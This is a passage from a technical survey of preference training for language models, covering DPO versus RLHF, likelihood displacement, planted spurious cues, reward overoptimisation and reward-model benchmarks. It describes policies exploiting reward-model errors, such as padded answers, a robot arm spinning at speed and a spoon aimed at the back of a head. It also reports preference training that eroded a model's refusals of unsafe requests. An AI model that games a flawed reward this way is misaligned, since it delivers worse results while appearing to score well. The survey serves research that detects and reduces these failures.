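Gopalan and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B on UltraFeedback and tested it on MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions. It answered 25.4% correctly before training, 27.1% after DPO and 39.3% after AuxDPO. When they trained on questions from MMLU-Pro itself, accuracy was 46.6% with DPO and 52.0% with AuxDPO. These gains are consistent with the theory, but AuxDPO also adds two trainable numbers per preference pair, so we can't tell from accuracy alone whether it helped by correcting the misspecification.

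### When does a separate reward model help?

A separate reward model helps only if it can represent people's preferences better than the policy can. Shi and colleagues work out which method produces the better policy when one or both models are too limited. They assume unlimited data and perfect optimisation, and judge each policy by its true reward minus the KL penalty.

| Can the reward model express the true reward? | Can the policy model express the best policy? | Better method |
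|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Both find the best policy |
| Yes | No | RLHF is at least as good, and sometimes better |
| No | Yes | DPO is at least as good, and sometimes better |
| No | No | Equal if both can express the same rewards; otherwise it depends on the task |

The three-response example belongs in the second row if the reward model is unrestricted. In the third row, adding a reward model loses information that DPO would have used.

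Shi and colleagues also consider online DPO, which collects new comparisons as the policy changes. It can outperform both methods when the reward model and the policy have the same limitations, but it does not always close the gap when only the policy is too limited.

They tested these predictions on the 774-million-parameter GPT-2, using another GPT-2 model to supply the true rewards. They limited the policy by freezing the first half of its layers, and the reward model by training only its last block and its final weights. RLHF did better than online DPO when only the policy was limited, and worse when only the reward model was. The experiments confirm the direction of the effects, but they don't show which case is typical, because the models are small and the restrictions are artificial.

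Shi and colleagues give a reason to expect limited policies to be the more common problem. A reward model scores a finished response, but a policy has to choose each token before the rest of the response exists. DPO therefore has to learn how promising each partial response is. That depends on both the reward and what the reference model would write next, so the policy's target can be complicated even when the reward is simple.

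This also affects how much data DPO needs. Shi and colleagues construct a task with two-token responses in which only k of d features affect the reward of the first token. With n preference pairs, a reward model that favours solutions with few features has an error of at most about √(k log d / n), while DPO's error is at least about d/n. DPO's lower bound shrinks faster as n grows, so the two bounds establish an advantage for the reward model only when data are scarce. With 1,000 features of which 10 matter, and ignoring constants, they would establish this advantage only below about 14,000 pairs.

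Shi and colleagues tested both methods on 1,000 to 9,000 human preference pairs and found that the separate reward model's advantage over the implicit reward grew as the number of pairs fell. Scarce data may also increase reliance on spurious features, because a model with too few examples to learn a complicated target can still learn an obvious cue, but they did not test this.

### Why preferred responses can become less likely

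DPO's loss depends only on the gap between two log-ratios, so it can fall while both responses become less likely. For example, if the log-probability of the preferred response drops by 2 and that of the rejected one drops by 5, the gap grows by 3. In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) call the drop in the preferred response's probability "likelihood displacement". They found large drops even when they trained models on a single prompt with one-token responses.

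In one run, training the language model OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never" reduced the probability of "No" from 0.85 to 0.01 at its lowest and made "Yes" more likely. Training Llama-3-8B to prefer "Sure" to "Yes" reduced the probability of "Sure" from 0.98 to 0.39 and shifted probability towards words such as "No" and "Never". In other runs, the probability shifted to harmless variants, such as the same word without a capital letter.

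The words' weights can explain this reversal. Suppose the main number in each word's weights measures agreement, with 1 for "Yes", −1 for "No" and −1.5 for "Never". To favour "No" over "Never", training moves the hidden representation by a multiple of their difference, −1 − (−1.5) = 0.5, which is towards agreement. A step of 0.5 raises the raw score of "Yes" by 0.5 and lowers "No" by 0.5 and "Never" by 0.75. The loss improves because "Never" falls further than "No".

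The effect can undo safety training. Razin and colleagues used preference pairs to teach Llama-3-8B-Instruct to refuse unsafe requests, but its refusal rate on a safety test fell from 74.4% to 33.4%. Training had moved probability from the preferred refusals to harmful answers. Removing the pairs whose responses had the most similar hidden representations prevented this and worked better than adding a loss term that directly rewards the preferred response's likelihood.

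*3D-Properties* (Yan, Miao and colleagues, 2025) attributes the fall to how sensitive the loss is to each response's probability. If the preferred response has a probability of 0.3 and the rejected one 0.003, the loss is 100 times as sensitive to a small change in the rejected response's probability. In a simulation with four prompts and ten responses, the preferred responses first became more likely, then less likely as probability moved to responses not in the data. The effect was milder when the policy already gave the training responses a fairly high probability.

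However, this imbalance depends on the choice of units. The loss is equally sensitive to changes in the two log-probabilities, so the imbalance alone can't explain why the preferred response's likelihood falls. Something also has to link the two responses, and Yan and colleagues point to the tokens and patterns that preferred and rejected responses often share. *DPO-Shift* (2025) reports that the likelihoods of both responses fall on test data as well, so memorisation of the training pairs is not the whole explanation.

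When the likelihood of the preferred response falls, the implicit reward may still rank the two training responses correctly, since the gap between them may have widened as intended. A lower DPO loss, even on held-out pairs, therefore does not guarantee that the model will write the preferred response more often.

### Planted cues under three training methods

*Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models* (Shuieh, Singhal and colleagues at Scale AI, 2025) compared three training methods on data with planted spurious patterns. The methods were DPO; supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains a model to imitate the preferred responses; and Kahneman–Tversky Optimization (KTO), which learns from responses marked as good or bad instead of from pairs.

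The researchers built nine datasets covering mathematics, questions about a document and instructions with constraints. In some, preferred answers contained an irrelevant word or date that rejected answers lacked. Others covered only a narrow part of the task, such as mathematics problems whose answers all lay between 1 and 5. Each dataset had two versions, one with the pattern in 10% of the examples and one with it in 90%. The researchers trained three Llama models, with 3, 8 and 70 billion parameters, using every combination of dataset and method. They then tested the resulting 162 models on a wider range of problems.

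The table gives the average accuracy of the three models at 10% and then at 90%.

| Task and planted pattern | SFT | DPO | KTO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, irrelevant word | 55.1 → 56.7 | 77.5 → 78.1 | 80.2 → 80.7 |
| Mathematics, answers from 1 to 5 | 53.8 → 64.3 | 78.7 → 77.9 | 80.0 → 75.1 |
| Document, irrelevant word | 46.6 → 46.9 | 30.5 → 30.7 | 31.1 → 30.6 |
| Document, irrelevant date | 39.9 → 42.3 | 31.1 → 30.2 | 30.4 → 31.7 |
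| Document, answer late in the text | 43.9 → 32.0 | 30.5 → 30.1 | 30.2 → 29.0 |
| Document, preferred answer is "no answer" | 46.5 → 10.8 | 30.9 → 28.4 | 30.7 → 20.0 |
| Instructions, three-word vocabulary | 38.5 → 32.9 | 40.1 → 37.1 | 38.4 → 39.9 |

On the remaining two instruction tasks, SFT and KTO scored close to zero and DPO no more than 13.3%.

Shuieh and colleagues conclude that DPO and KTO are better for mathematics and that SFT is better for questions about documents. Their conclusion reflects overall accuracy, but the change in accuracy between 10% and 90% measures the effect of the planted patterns more directly. The irrelevant words and dates hardly mattered for any method. The largest losses were SFT's on document questions, where its accuracy fell 36 points when most preferred answers were "no answer". DPO never lost more than about three points.

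DPO's stability may partly reflect lighter training. SFT made three passes over the data at a learning rate of 0.00002, while DPO made one pass at 0.000003. A model that changes little in training learns little of either the task or the planted pattern. Scores for the original models would help test this explanation, but the comparison doesn't include them. It also has no separate reward model, so it can't show whether one would have been less affected by the planted cues than DPO's implicit reward.

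### Raw likelihood as a score

*Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (Nalisnick et al., 2019) showed that image models trained on photographs of animals and vehicles could give higher likelihoods to pictures of house numbers, which were not in their training data, than to the kinds of photographs they were trained on. This was a problem for researchers who, before preference training became common, had hoped that likelihood alone could show whether data were familiar to a model.

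Even a perfect model can give unfamiliar data a high likelihood. Suppose a coin lands heads 60% of the time, and a model has learned this probability exactly. In 100 flips, a sequence of 100 heads is about 11 million times as probable as any particular sequence with 60 heads. Yet almost every sequence we observe will have close to 60 heads, because there are so many such sequences. A detector that treats high likelihood as a sign of familiarity would rank the all-heads sequence as the most familiar.

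*Likelihood Ratios for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Ren et al., 2019) proposed dividing a model's likelihood by that of a second model trained to capture only background patterns. The ratio should cancel whatever the two models share, such as the effect of large plain areas in an image. DPO's implicit reward has the same form, with the reference model in place of the background model. But the reference model lacks the cue that the policy learns from preference data, so the ratio does not cancel it.

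*Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models* (Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath, 2021) proves that no method can be guaranteed to detect unfamiliar data better than chance without assumptions about which unfamiliar data matter. It also argues that errors in the models' estimated likelihoods explain the failures on images better than effects like the one in the coin example do. Likelihood ratios can therefore help detect a specified kind of unfamiliar data, but they are not a general test of familiarity.

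Likelihood has a related problem when used to pick correct answers, because different wordings of the same answer split its probability. Holtzman and colleagues (2021) called this *Surface Form Competition*. Suppose a model gives "computer" a probability of 25%, "PC" 20%, "laptop" 15% and "television" 30%. Some kind of computer has a total probability of 60%, but picking the single most probable answer would select "television". They proposed dividing each answer's probability by its probability without the specific question, which is again a ratio of likelihoods.

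*Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* (Wiegreffe et al., 2023) found that listing the possible answers in the prompt and giving at least one worked example removed most of the competition between wordings. However, for some models, both these prompts and the corrections for competition left accuracy unchanged or made it worse. Competition between wordings is therefore real, but it doesn't explain every wrong answer.

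Researchers still use likelihood to test language models. In one MMLU-Pro evaluation, Gopalan and colleagues counted a question as correct if the model gave the right answer a higher likelihood than a wrong one. They also checked the model's generated answers, which avoids using the probability of one particular wording to measure what the model would answer.

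## What happens when a policy is optimised against a score that fits well?

When developers optimise a policy against a score that fits well, the true quality of its responses usually rises at first, but it can then fall while the score keeps rising. A held-out test averages the reward model's errors over responses like those in the training data, but optimisation shifts the policy towards the responses that score highest. Some of these may have been so rare in the data that the labels hardly constrained their scores. If the reward model scores one of them far too high, the policy can end up producing it almost every time.

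### A rare error that takes over the policy

Suppose a prompt has three possible responses. A good answer has a true reward of 1, a mediocre answer has 0.5, and a padded 3,000-word answer has 0. The reference model writes the good answer 20% of the time, the padded one once in 100,000 times, and the mediocre one the rest of the time, so its average true reward is 0.6. The reward model scores the good and mediocre answers correctly but gives the padded answer a 2.

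The usual tests almost never reveal this mistake. The average error over the reference model's responses is 0.00002. If people's choices between pairs of these responses follow the Bradley–Terry model, the mistake raises the expected loss by about 0.00001. A test set of 10,000 pairs has an 82% chance of containing no padded answer.

A policy that maximised only the learned reward would still write the padded answer every time. The table shows the best policy for the learned reward under KL penalties of different strengths.

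| β | KL divergence from the reference model | Share of padded answers | Average learned reward | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.02 | 0.004% | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| 0.2 | 0.73 | 0.6% | 0.88 | 0.87 |
| 0.15 | 1.26 | 3% | 0.97 | 0.91 |
| 0.1 | 5.97 | 52% | 1.51 | 0.48 |
| 0.05 | 11.5 | nearly 100% | 2.00 | 0.00 |

A strong penalty makes the error harmless but keeps the policy close to the reference model's mediocre answers. Rarity offers less protection than one might expect. At β = 0.1, the padded answer needs a score of about 2 to make up half the policy's output. An answer 100,000 times rarer would need a score of only about 3.1, but its contribution to the average error would fall from 0.00002 to 0.0000000003.

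### When does a low error guarantee a good policy?

*The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (Fluri, Lang and colleagues, 2025) uses the term error-regret mismatch for cases where a reward model has low error on its data distribution but produces a policy with high regret. Regret here is the true return a policy loses compared with the best policy, divided by the gap in true return between the best and worst policies. It runs from 0 to 1, and a policy that always writes the padded answer has a regret of 1.

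Lukas Fluri gives the formal definition in an online summary of the paper. Choose a tolerance ε for the reward model's error and a limit L for regret. A data distribution is safe if the policy's regret is below L whenever two conditions hold:

- The average absolute difference between the learned and true rewards, divided by the range of the true reward, is at most ε on that distribution.
- The policy maximises the learned reward, minus a regularisation penalty if there is one.

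A single reward model that meets the error condition but leads to high regret makes the distribution unsafe, even if training is unlikely to produce that model.

The positive result is that if the data give some probability to every action in every state, a small enough error guarantees low regret. Without a penalty, it is enough that

ε < (1 − γ)/√2 · (range of returns / range of rewards) · p_min · L,

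where γ is the discount factor and p_min is the smallest probability that the data give to any pair of state and action. No bound of this form that holds in every environment can be larger by more than a factor of √2.

The three-response example shows where p_min comes from. For a bad response to score as high as the best one, the reward model's errors on the two must add up to at least the difference in their true rewards. The average weights each error by the response's probability, so a large error on a very rare response barely raises it. In the example, an error of 1 on the padded answer is enough for it to tie with the good one but adds only 0.00001 to the average, so guaranteeing a regret below 0.5 would require an average error below 0.00001. Real language models can produce far more responses, many of them much rarer than one in 100,000, so no developer could verify an error that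 small.

The negative result applies to any fixed error tolerance ε. A data distribution is unsafe if some policy has a regret of at least L and everything that policy does has a total probability below ε in the data, because a reward model can then overrate only what this policy does and be exactly right everywhere else. Fluri's example is a chatbot that should refuse dangerous requests. Harmful answers can come in many styles, such as one with a cat emoji in place of every space, and some of these styles will be almost absent from the training data.

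Better coverage cannot always solve this. For an error tolerance of ε, every data distribution is unsafe if there are at least 1/ε bad policies whose behaviour never overlaps. For example, if the tolerance is 1% and there are 100 separate styles of harmful answer, at least one style must make up 1% or less of the data distribution.

Regularisation towards a reference policy changes both results but doesn't remove the problem. If the reference policy can still be improved under the penalised true reward, a small enough error guarantees that training will produce a policy with lower regret than the reference. But RLHF with a KL penalty remains unsafe if, for every prompt, the reference model gives some bad response a low enough probability. Fluri expects this to be common, because a language model gives most possible responses a tiny probability.

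These theorems show that a harmful reward model can fit the data, but they don't show that training is likely to find one. Fluri and colleagues acknowledge that deep learning often does better than the worst case. They also derived exact conditions for the safety of policies trained without a penalty, but checking these conditions requires the true reward, which developers don't know.

### Accurate reward models that trained poor policies

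Experiments with simulated robots show that ordinary training can produce such reward models. In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) used three tasks: reaching a target with a robot arm, feeding a person with a spoon, and scratching an itch on a person's arm. Each task had a known true reward, and the team used it to label 52,326 comparisons between recorded attempts. They trained a reward model on these labels, trained a policy against it, and compared that policy with one trained on the true reward.

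| Task | Reward model's test accuracy | True return: learned reward / true reward | Success rate: learned reward / true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching | 96.6% | −42.7 / −5.6 | 10% / 83% |
| Feeding | 97.6% | −27.4 / 128.9 | 60% / 99% |
| Scratching | 92.8% | −47.2 / 248.4 | 1% / 97% |

Poor policies could also have resulted from a failure of reinforcement learning, so the team compared the returns of the poor and good policies under the learned reward. The poor policy had the higher return in all three tasks (277 against 124 for feeding). Reinforcement learning had therefore succeeded in raising the learned reward, and the problem was the reward itself.

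Tien and colleagues looked for the fault with saliency maps, which show how much a small change in each input would change the reward. In the reaching task, the learned reward rose slightly with the speed of the arm's joints, because speed and true reward were weakly correlated in the training data. The policy spun the arm far faster than in any recorded attempt, so even a small weight on speed produced a large reward. The mixed weights in the running example fail in the same way when a response is much longer than any in training.

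The feeding robot moved the spoon towards the back of the person's head. Most recorded attempts approached the mouth from the front, so the reward model had learned to give higher reward for a lower signed difference between the positions of the spoon and the mouth, instead of for a smaller distance between them. The spoon's position is an intended feature, but the model had learned the wrong function of it.

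The team then varied the conditions of training:

- **Distractor features.** In the reaching task, the reward model's inputs included joint angles and speeds, which don't affect the true reward. Removing them greatly improved the policy, and performance fell almost steadily as more of them stayed in. Removing distractors didn't help with feeding, where the problem was the spoon's position.
- **Label noise.** Several kinds of rater error made policies much worse while test accuracy stayed high. A reward model with 99.5% validation accuracy led to worse behaviour than one with 98.5% that had trained on less data.
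- **Hidden state.** When the reward model in the feeding task couldn't observe the food, the policy's success rate fell from 97% to 4%. The robot brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled the food on the way. A policy trained on the true reward succeeded 99% of the time without observing the food, so the missing information mattered for learning the reward but not for performing the task.
- **Complex features.** For scratching, more data, a larger network, perfect labels and the removal of distractors all failed to produce a good policy. Performance rose sharply once the inputs included a feature that recorded whether a scratch had taken place.

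With a finite dataset, noise makes it harder to rule out a small weight on a correlated feature. This is consistent with the finding that noisy comparisons identify a reward more fully than noiseless ones, because that finding assumes unlimited data.

Tien and colleagues also measured the distance between the learned and true rewards. Rewards learned from noisy labels were closer to the true reward than those learned from perfect labels on the reward model's training data, but further from it on the states that policies visited during reinforcement learning. A test on the training distribution would therefore have favoured the worse reward models.

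Finally, the team added a penalty on the KL divergence, estimated by a second network, to keep the policy near the training data. Performance got even worse, because the policy learned to exploit that network's errors too.

### When the reward model learns another goal

Chen, Toyer and Shkurti (2024), in *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning*, built six small grid-world tasks with planted spurious features. In offline learning, the reward model learns from a fixed set of recorded attempts. In three of the tasks, an agent has to reach a goal while carrying a glass of water, which ripples as the agent moves and settles when it stops. Agents in the recordings often go straight to the goal and stop there, so still water predicts success. A policy trained to keep the water still can do so by stopping anywhere, even away from the goal.

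The training and test environments in these three tasks are identical, so any shift in the data comes from the policy's own behaviour. In the other three tasks, the environment changes as well. For example, the goal is in its usual position in about 90% of training layouts but can appear elsewhere in the test.

Results with the standard method varied widely between random seeds. On a water task with lava to avoid, returns over five seeds averaged 8.7, with a standard deviation of 12.8. Chen and colleagues attribute such differences mainly to how often the reward model learned the spurious goal.

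The proposed method, IMPEC, chooses the recordings expected to be most informative about the reward model's weights and ranks them all in a single list. It raised the average return on the lava task to 17.7 and reduced the standard deviation to 2.0. It also had the highest average on five of the six tasks, although five seeds provide only weak statistical evidence. Two other methods that actively choose comparisons were often no better than the standard one, so choosing informative comparisons did not reliably prevent the confusion.

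### Measuring the rise and fall of true reward

Overoptimisation is the stage at which raising the learned reward lowers the true one. Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton measured it in language models in 2022, using a fixed "gold" reward model in place of human raters. According to *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026), gold reward rose with the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, then declined. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) adds that larger reward models led to higher gold scores, while policy size made little difference across the two sizes tested. Later work found the same rise and fall in methods without a separate reward model, such as DPO, where a 6.9-billion-parameter model overoptimised less than a 1-billion-parameter one.

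In best-of-N sampling, the gain in score grows with the square root of the KL divergence from the original policy when N is large. If scores are normally distributed, the highest of N independent draws lies roughly √(2 log N) standard deviations above the average, and selecting it moves the policy by a KL divergence of about log N − 1.

Aouad and colleagues extend this reasoning to the amount of preference data. If the gold rewards of different responses are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation σ, no policy can gain more than

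σ √(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}),

where K is the KL divergence allowed, M is the number of comparisons and p is the share of responses that are relevant to a given prompt. The second limit arises because M comparisons involve at most 2M responses and reveal nothing about the others. Developers should therefore let K grow only with the logarithm of the amount of data, since moving further risks overoptimisation.

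The team tested this using a gold model with 70 billion parameters and reward models with 0.6 to 4 billion, trained on M comparisons, with M between 600 and 300,000. For the smallest reward model, a curve based on √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in peak gold reward and a curve based on log M explained 99.0%, so the data hardly distinguish the two. A straight line in M explained only 57.1%. If the gain is proportional to √(log M), going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons raises it by only about 40%.

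This theory treats the rewards of different responses as independent, but a real reward model generalises between responses that share features. It can therefore apply both what it has learned about quality and a mistaken preference for a spurious feature, such as length, to new responses.

Collecting new comparisons as the policy changes can delay the decline. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran four rounds of RLHF, each time collecting preferences on responses from the latest policy. In the first round, gold reward turned negative beyond a KL divergence of about 200. By the fourth, it stayed positive at high divergences, and the gap between learned and gold reward had narrowed. But gains levelled off after three rounds, and some overoptimisation remained. Policies that continued from an overoptimised one often failed to recover, so restarting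 from the original policy was safer.

The KL divergence at which the decline begins varies. *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025) reports severe overoptimisation in a model with 2.8 billion parameters at divergences similar to those that caused no immediate collapse in models with 1 billion and 6.9 billion. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) argues that the responses a KL limit allows differ from those the reward model can score reliably.

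The KL divergence doesn't show whether a policy has moved towards better responses. At β = 0.2, the policy has a KL divergence of 0.73 and an average true reward of 0.87. A policy that writes the padded answer 10% of the time, and keeps the reference model's proportions among the other answers, has a similar divergence of 0.83 but an average true reward of only 0.54.

### When is an imperfect score good enough?

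*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes overoptimisation as unavoidable when the reward comes from a learned model. An imperfect reward model can still train a good policy if developers stop early enough, and it can work better than a more accurate one.

*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) explains that accuracy depends only on the order of the scores, while reinforcement learning also depends on the gaps between them. Scores of 0.501 for the good answer and 0.5 for the mediocre one rank the two correctly, but with exact gradients and no KL penalty, training on them would raise the good answer's probability 500 times more slowly than training on the true rewards of 1 and 0.5.

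Razin and colleagues measure these gaps by reward variance, the variance of the scores over the responses the current policy is likely to produce. They prove that the time needed for a given gain grows at least as fast as the variance to the power of −1/3. Reducing the variance by a factor of 1,000 raises this minimum time tenfold, even if every ranking is correct. The variance also depends on the policy, so a reward model that works well for one language model may work poorly for another.

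In one experiment, researchers trained a language model with 2.8 billion parameters, treating the reward model ArmoRM as the true reward. They compared several learned reward models with a compressed version of ArmoRM that ranked every pair of responses correctly but left only small gaps between their scores. Training on the compressed version raised the true reward more slowly than training on the less accurate learned models. In the first few passes over the data, training on one learned model raised the true reward more than training on ArmoRM itself. With longer training, the policies trained on learned rewards stopped improving sooner than the others, and some got worse.

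The size of the gaps doesn't matter for best-of-N sampling, where a perfectly accurate reward model is always the best choice.

Reward model accuracy also depended on which responses were used for testing. A reward model trained only on existing comparisons ranked 76.2% of such pairs correctly, but only 58.7% of pairs sampled from the policy. One trained only on the policy's own responses ranked 63.0% of the existing pairs and 66.0% of the policy's pairs correctly. Razin and colleagues found that reward models with high accuracy on existing data but low accuracy on the policy's responses worked poorly for training policies and tended to cause overoptimisation.

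*When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) shows that some errors do little or no harm. For example, an incorrect score below the policy's average is harmless because training generally moves probability away from such a response anyway. The exception is when the best response gets the low score.

An error is also harmless when it affects a response that the initial policy hardly ever produces. Each response affects the gradient in proportion to its probability, so a very rare one has almost no influence at first. This is compatible with the theorems of Fluri and colleagues, which rely on exactly such errors, because those theorems concern the policy that fully maximises the learned reward, while Shang and colleagues consider training for a limited time.

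In the three-response example, suppose the policy has a separate parameter for each response and follows the exact gradient without a penalty. The good answer reaches a probability of 95% after about 31 units of training time, when the padded answer is about half as likely as it was at the start. The padded answer would eventually take over, but only after more than 100 million units. The general guarantee of Shang and colleagues is much more conservative, because the initial probability it allows for misjudged responses shrinks exponentially with training time.

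Rarity protects a real language model less, because different responses share parameters. Shang and colleagues' equations show that training on one response also changes the probability of others with similar features. If a reward model overrates length in general, training can reinforce moderately long answers from the start because they are already common, and this can make much longer answers more likely too. A spurious feature can therefore gradually lead the policy to responses it would almost never have produced at first.

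Some errors in the score even speed up learning. If a mediocre response is much more common than the best one, a policy trained on the true reward can first concentrate on the mediocre response and stay there for a long time. A score that is wrongly low for the mediocre response avoids this delay. Shang and colleagues found a similar effect when they trained a language model to satisfy two constraints at once. When one constraint was much easier than the other, giving half the reward for each could lead the model to learn only the easier one, while rewarding only fully correct responses could teach it both. In other cases, partial rewards worked and all-or-nothing rewards failed.

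Shang and colleagues used this analysis to design an accuracy measure that ignores mistakes unlikely to do harm. They trained four language models with 13 reward models each and compared the measure with the gain in true reward. The new measure usually predicted the gain better than ordinary accuracy did, but its correlation with the gain stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative.

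## How are reward models tested for reliance on spurious features, and what do the tests find?

Researchers can check reward models for reliance on spurious features before training a policy. They test the models on new preference pairs, on benchmarks that set substance against style, and on edited responses that differ in one feature. They also examine what the models have learned. In these tests, recent reward models still respond to jargon, hedging, flattery, the order of answers and length, although some of the newest models penalise length instead of rewarding it.

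### Accuracy on held-out preferences

Developers usually start with held-out accuracy, which is how often the reward model gives the higher score to the response people preferred, measured on pairs not used in training. These pairs normally contain the same spurious cues as the training data.

In the running example, the intended weights and the mixed weights (0.3 on quality and 0.1 on length) rank every pair in the same order, so both match 60% of the labels, the most any model can achieve. A model that uses only length matches 55%. Held-out accuracy can therefore distinguish the length-only model from the intended one, but it can't distinguish the mixed weights from the intended weights, however many pairs are tested.

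Accuracy also counts every disagreement with a label as the model's mistake. In *SEAL*, Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues (2025) studied an open reward model trained on 160,800 response pairs that Anthropic released for teaching language models to be helpful and harmless. Even after training on those labels, the model gave the higher score to the response that the human rejected in 26% of the pairs.

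The team also had GPT-4 Turbo judge which response was more helpful or harmless. Its choice matched the human label on 86% of the pairs that the reward model ranked correctly both before and after training on this dataset, but on only 34% of those it ranked wrongly both times. Some of the reward model's apparent errors may therefore be due to doubtful labels, and reproducing those labels would raise its accuracy without bringing it closer to the intended target. But the two language models could also share a bias, so their agreement doesn't prove that the human labels are wrong.

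Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026), in *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, suggest holding out all the data from some response models or groups of users for testing, which can make shortcuts less useful. They found that reward models trained on PRISM, a public dataset of user-rated conversations with 21 language models, strongly favour some of these models, broadly in line with users' preferences. If the test pairs come from the same 21 models, a reward model can improve its accuracy by recognising which model wrote a response.

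### Benchmarks that set substance against style

*RewardBench* (2024) introduced the first widely used benchmark for reward models, which pairs a good and a bad response to each prompt. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) reported that among the top reward models, higher RewardBench scores correlated with worse results after RLHF.

*RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) describes a weakness in some benchmarks that could contribute to such results. To save money, benchmark builders often take the good response from a strong language model and the bad response from a weak one, so a reward model can do well by recognising the strong model's style.

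RM-Bench takes most of its responses from one model, GPT-4o. For chat prompts, the researchers induced factual errors in the bad responses. For mathematics and code, they sampled several answers and kept one right and one wrong. Safety prompts test whether a reward model favours refusing dangerous requests and answering harmless ones that sound alarming.

Each response comes in three styles: concise, detailed in plain text, and detailed with Markdown formatting such as headings and lists. Comparing every good version with every bad one gives nine comparisons per prompt. Easy accuracy is measured on the three where the good response has the more elaborate style, normal accuracy on the three where the styles match, and hard accuracy on the three where the bad response has the more elaborate style. Guessing would score 50% on each measure.

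For a prompt about Schrödinger's cat, the reward model URM-LLaMa-3-8B gave a score of 4.48 to a correct one-sentence explanation that mentioned quantum superposition. Replacing "superposition" with "entanglement" made the explanation wrong but lowered the score only to 4.47. Adding a vague closing phrase to the wrong version raised its score to 4.66.

The table shows four of the models that Liu and colleagues tested in October 2024. Developers have since released stronger ones.

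| Reward model | Easy | Normal | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 89.0% | 74.7% | 46.6% |
| Nemotron-340B-Reward | 81.0% | 71.4% | 56.1% |
| BTRM-Qwen2-7B | 90.7% | 69.7% | 34.5% |
| SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct | 57.5% | 67.6% | 69.4% |

The Skywork model had the highest average, but its accuracy on the hard mathematics comparisons was only 28.4%. SOLAR was more accurate on the hard comparisons than on the easy ones, so it apparently favoured plainer responses. A gap between easy and hard accuracy in either direction shows that style affects the score.

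A small gap doesn't show that style has no effect, because a reward model that gives weight to style reverses a ranking only if the style difference is large enough to outweigh the difference in quality. RM-Bench varies only length and formatting, so it doesn't test for features such as flattery.

### One right answer in four

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) mostly sets one correct response against three incorrect ones, which lowers the accuracy of random guessing to 25%. About 70% of its 1,865 prompts are previously unused questions from real users. The prompts test factual accuracy, mathematics, safety, relevance, and precise instructions such as answering without the letter u. Reward models score about 20 points lower on this benchmark than on the original RewardBench.

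Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B had the highest average score that Malik and colleagues reported, 84.1%. It scored 98.4% on relevance but only 66.3% on precise instructions. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) note in *One Bias After Another* that this model still led the ranking when they ran their own tests.

The sixth part of the benchmark tests for arbitrary preferences more directly. It contains 102 questions, such as "Name a color of the rainbow", that have several equally good answers. A reward model should score every correct answer above every incorrect one. The gap between its correct and incorrect answers should also be larger than the gap between its highest- and lowest-scoring correct answers. A model that scored "green" far above "red" would lose marks, even if it scored both above every incorrect answer. The leading model scored 81.2% on this part.

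The other five parts don't vary style systematically, so a reward model could score high on them while still relying somewhat on style. Malik and colleagues also found that benchmark scores predict best-of-N results well but are not enough for choosing a reward model for reinforcement learning.

### When the preferred style depends on the prompt

A feature can be spurious for one prompt and intended for another, as when technical language helps a specialist but not a child. *RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026) tests whether reward models change their rankings to suit the prompt. Each of the benchmark's 1,097 items has four responses that differ in formality, conciseness, technicality, objectivity and organisation. For each response, a language model wrote a prompt that should make it the best choice. For a question about armed robbery, one prompt asks for a precise legal definition and another for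 an explanation suited to a safety workshop for teenagers.

A fixed preference for one style cannot raise a model's score on this benchmark. A model that ignored the prompt would choose the same response all four times and be right once, for a score of 25%. In comparisons of two responses, it would be right half the time.

Zhou and Li tested 24 reward model configurations. The best, Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, ranked 70% of pairs correctly and picked the right response out of four about 49% of the time. Both scores are well above chance, but the model still chose the wrong style on many prompts. The scores don't show whether it had a fixed preference or misunderstood the request. The benchmark's answers also depend heavily on language models' judgement, although the researchers checked a fifth of the items by hand.

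Each prompt has two paraphrases, which test whether a model ranks the four responses the same way when only the wording of the request changes. Models that output a single score generally combined accuracy and consistency better than language models asked to judge the responses.

Whether DPO's implicit reward or an explicit reward model does better depends on the test, as it does with paraphrases and new subjects. On RM-Bench, the implicit reward was two to five points more accurate on average than explicit reward models trained on the same data. On RMGAP, a DPO model from the Tulu 3 family ranked 55% of pairs correctly, compared with 63% for an explicit reward model from the same family.

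### Changing one feature at a time

Benchmarks usually compare responses that differ in several ways, whereas a counterfactual pair consists of two versions of a response that differ only in one chosen feature. In the running example, lengthening a response by one unit without changing its quality changes the score by exactly the length weight. Comparing the two scores would show that the mixed model's length weight is 0.1, which held-out accuracy cannot show.

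The main weakness is that an edit may also change quality. Suppose an edit makes a response one unit longer and raises its quality by 0.1 units. A model with the intended weights would score the longer version 0.04 higher, and a tester would wrongly conclude that the model rewards length.

In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) tested five features: length, list formatting, jargon, flattery and vagueness. For each of 100 questions per feature, a language model rewrote a response to strengthen the feature, then rewrote the result to remove it. The team compared the two rewrites, rather than a rewrite and the original, so changes that come with any rewriting, such as smoother grammar, would appear in both.

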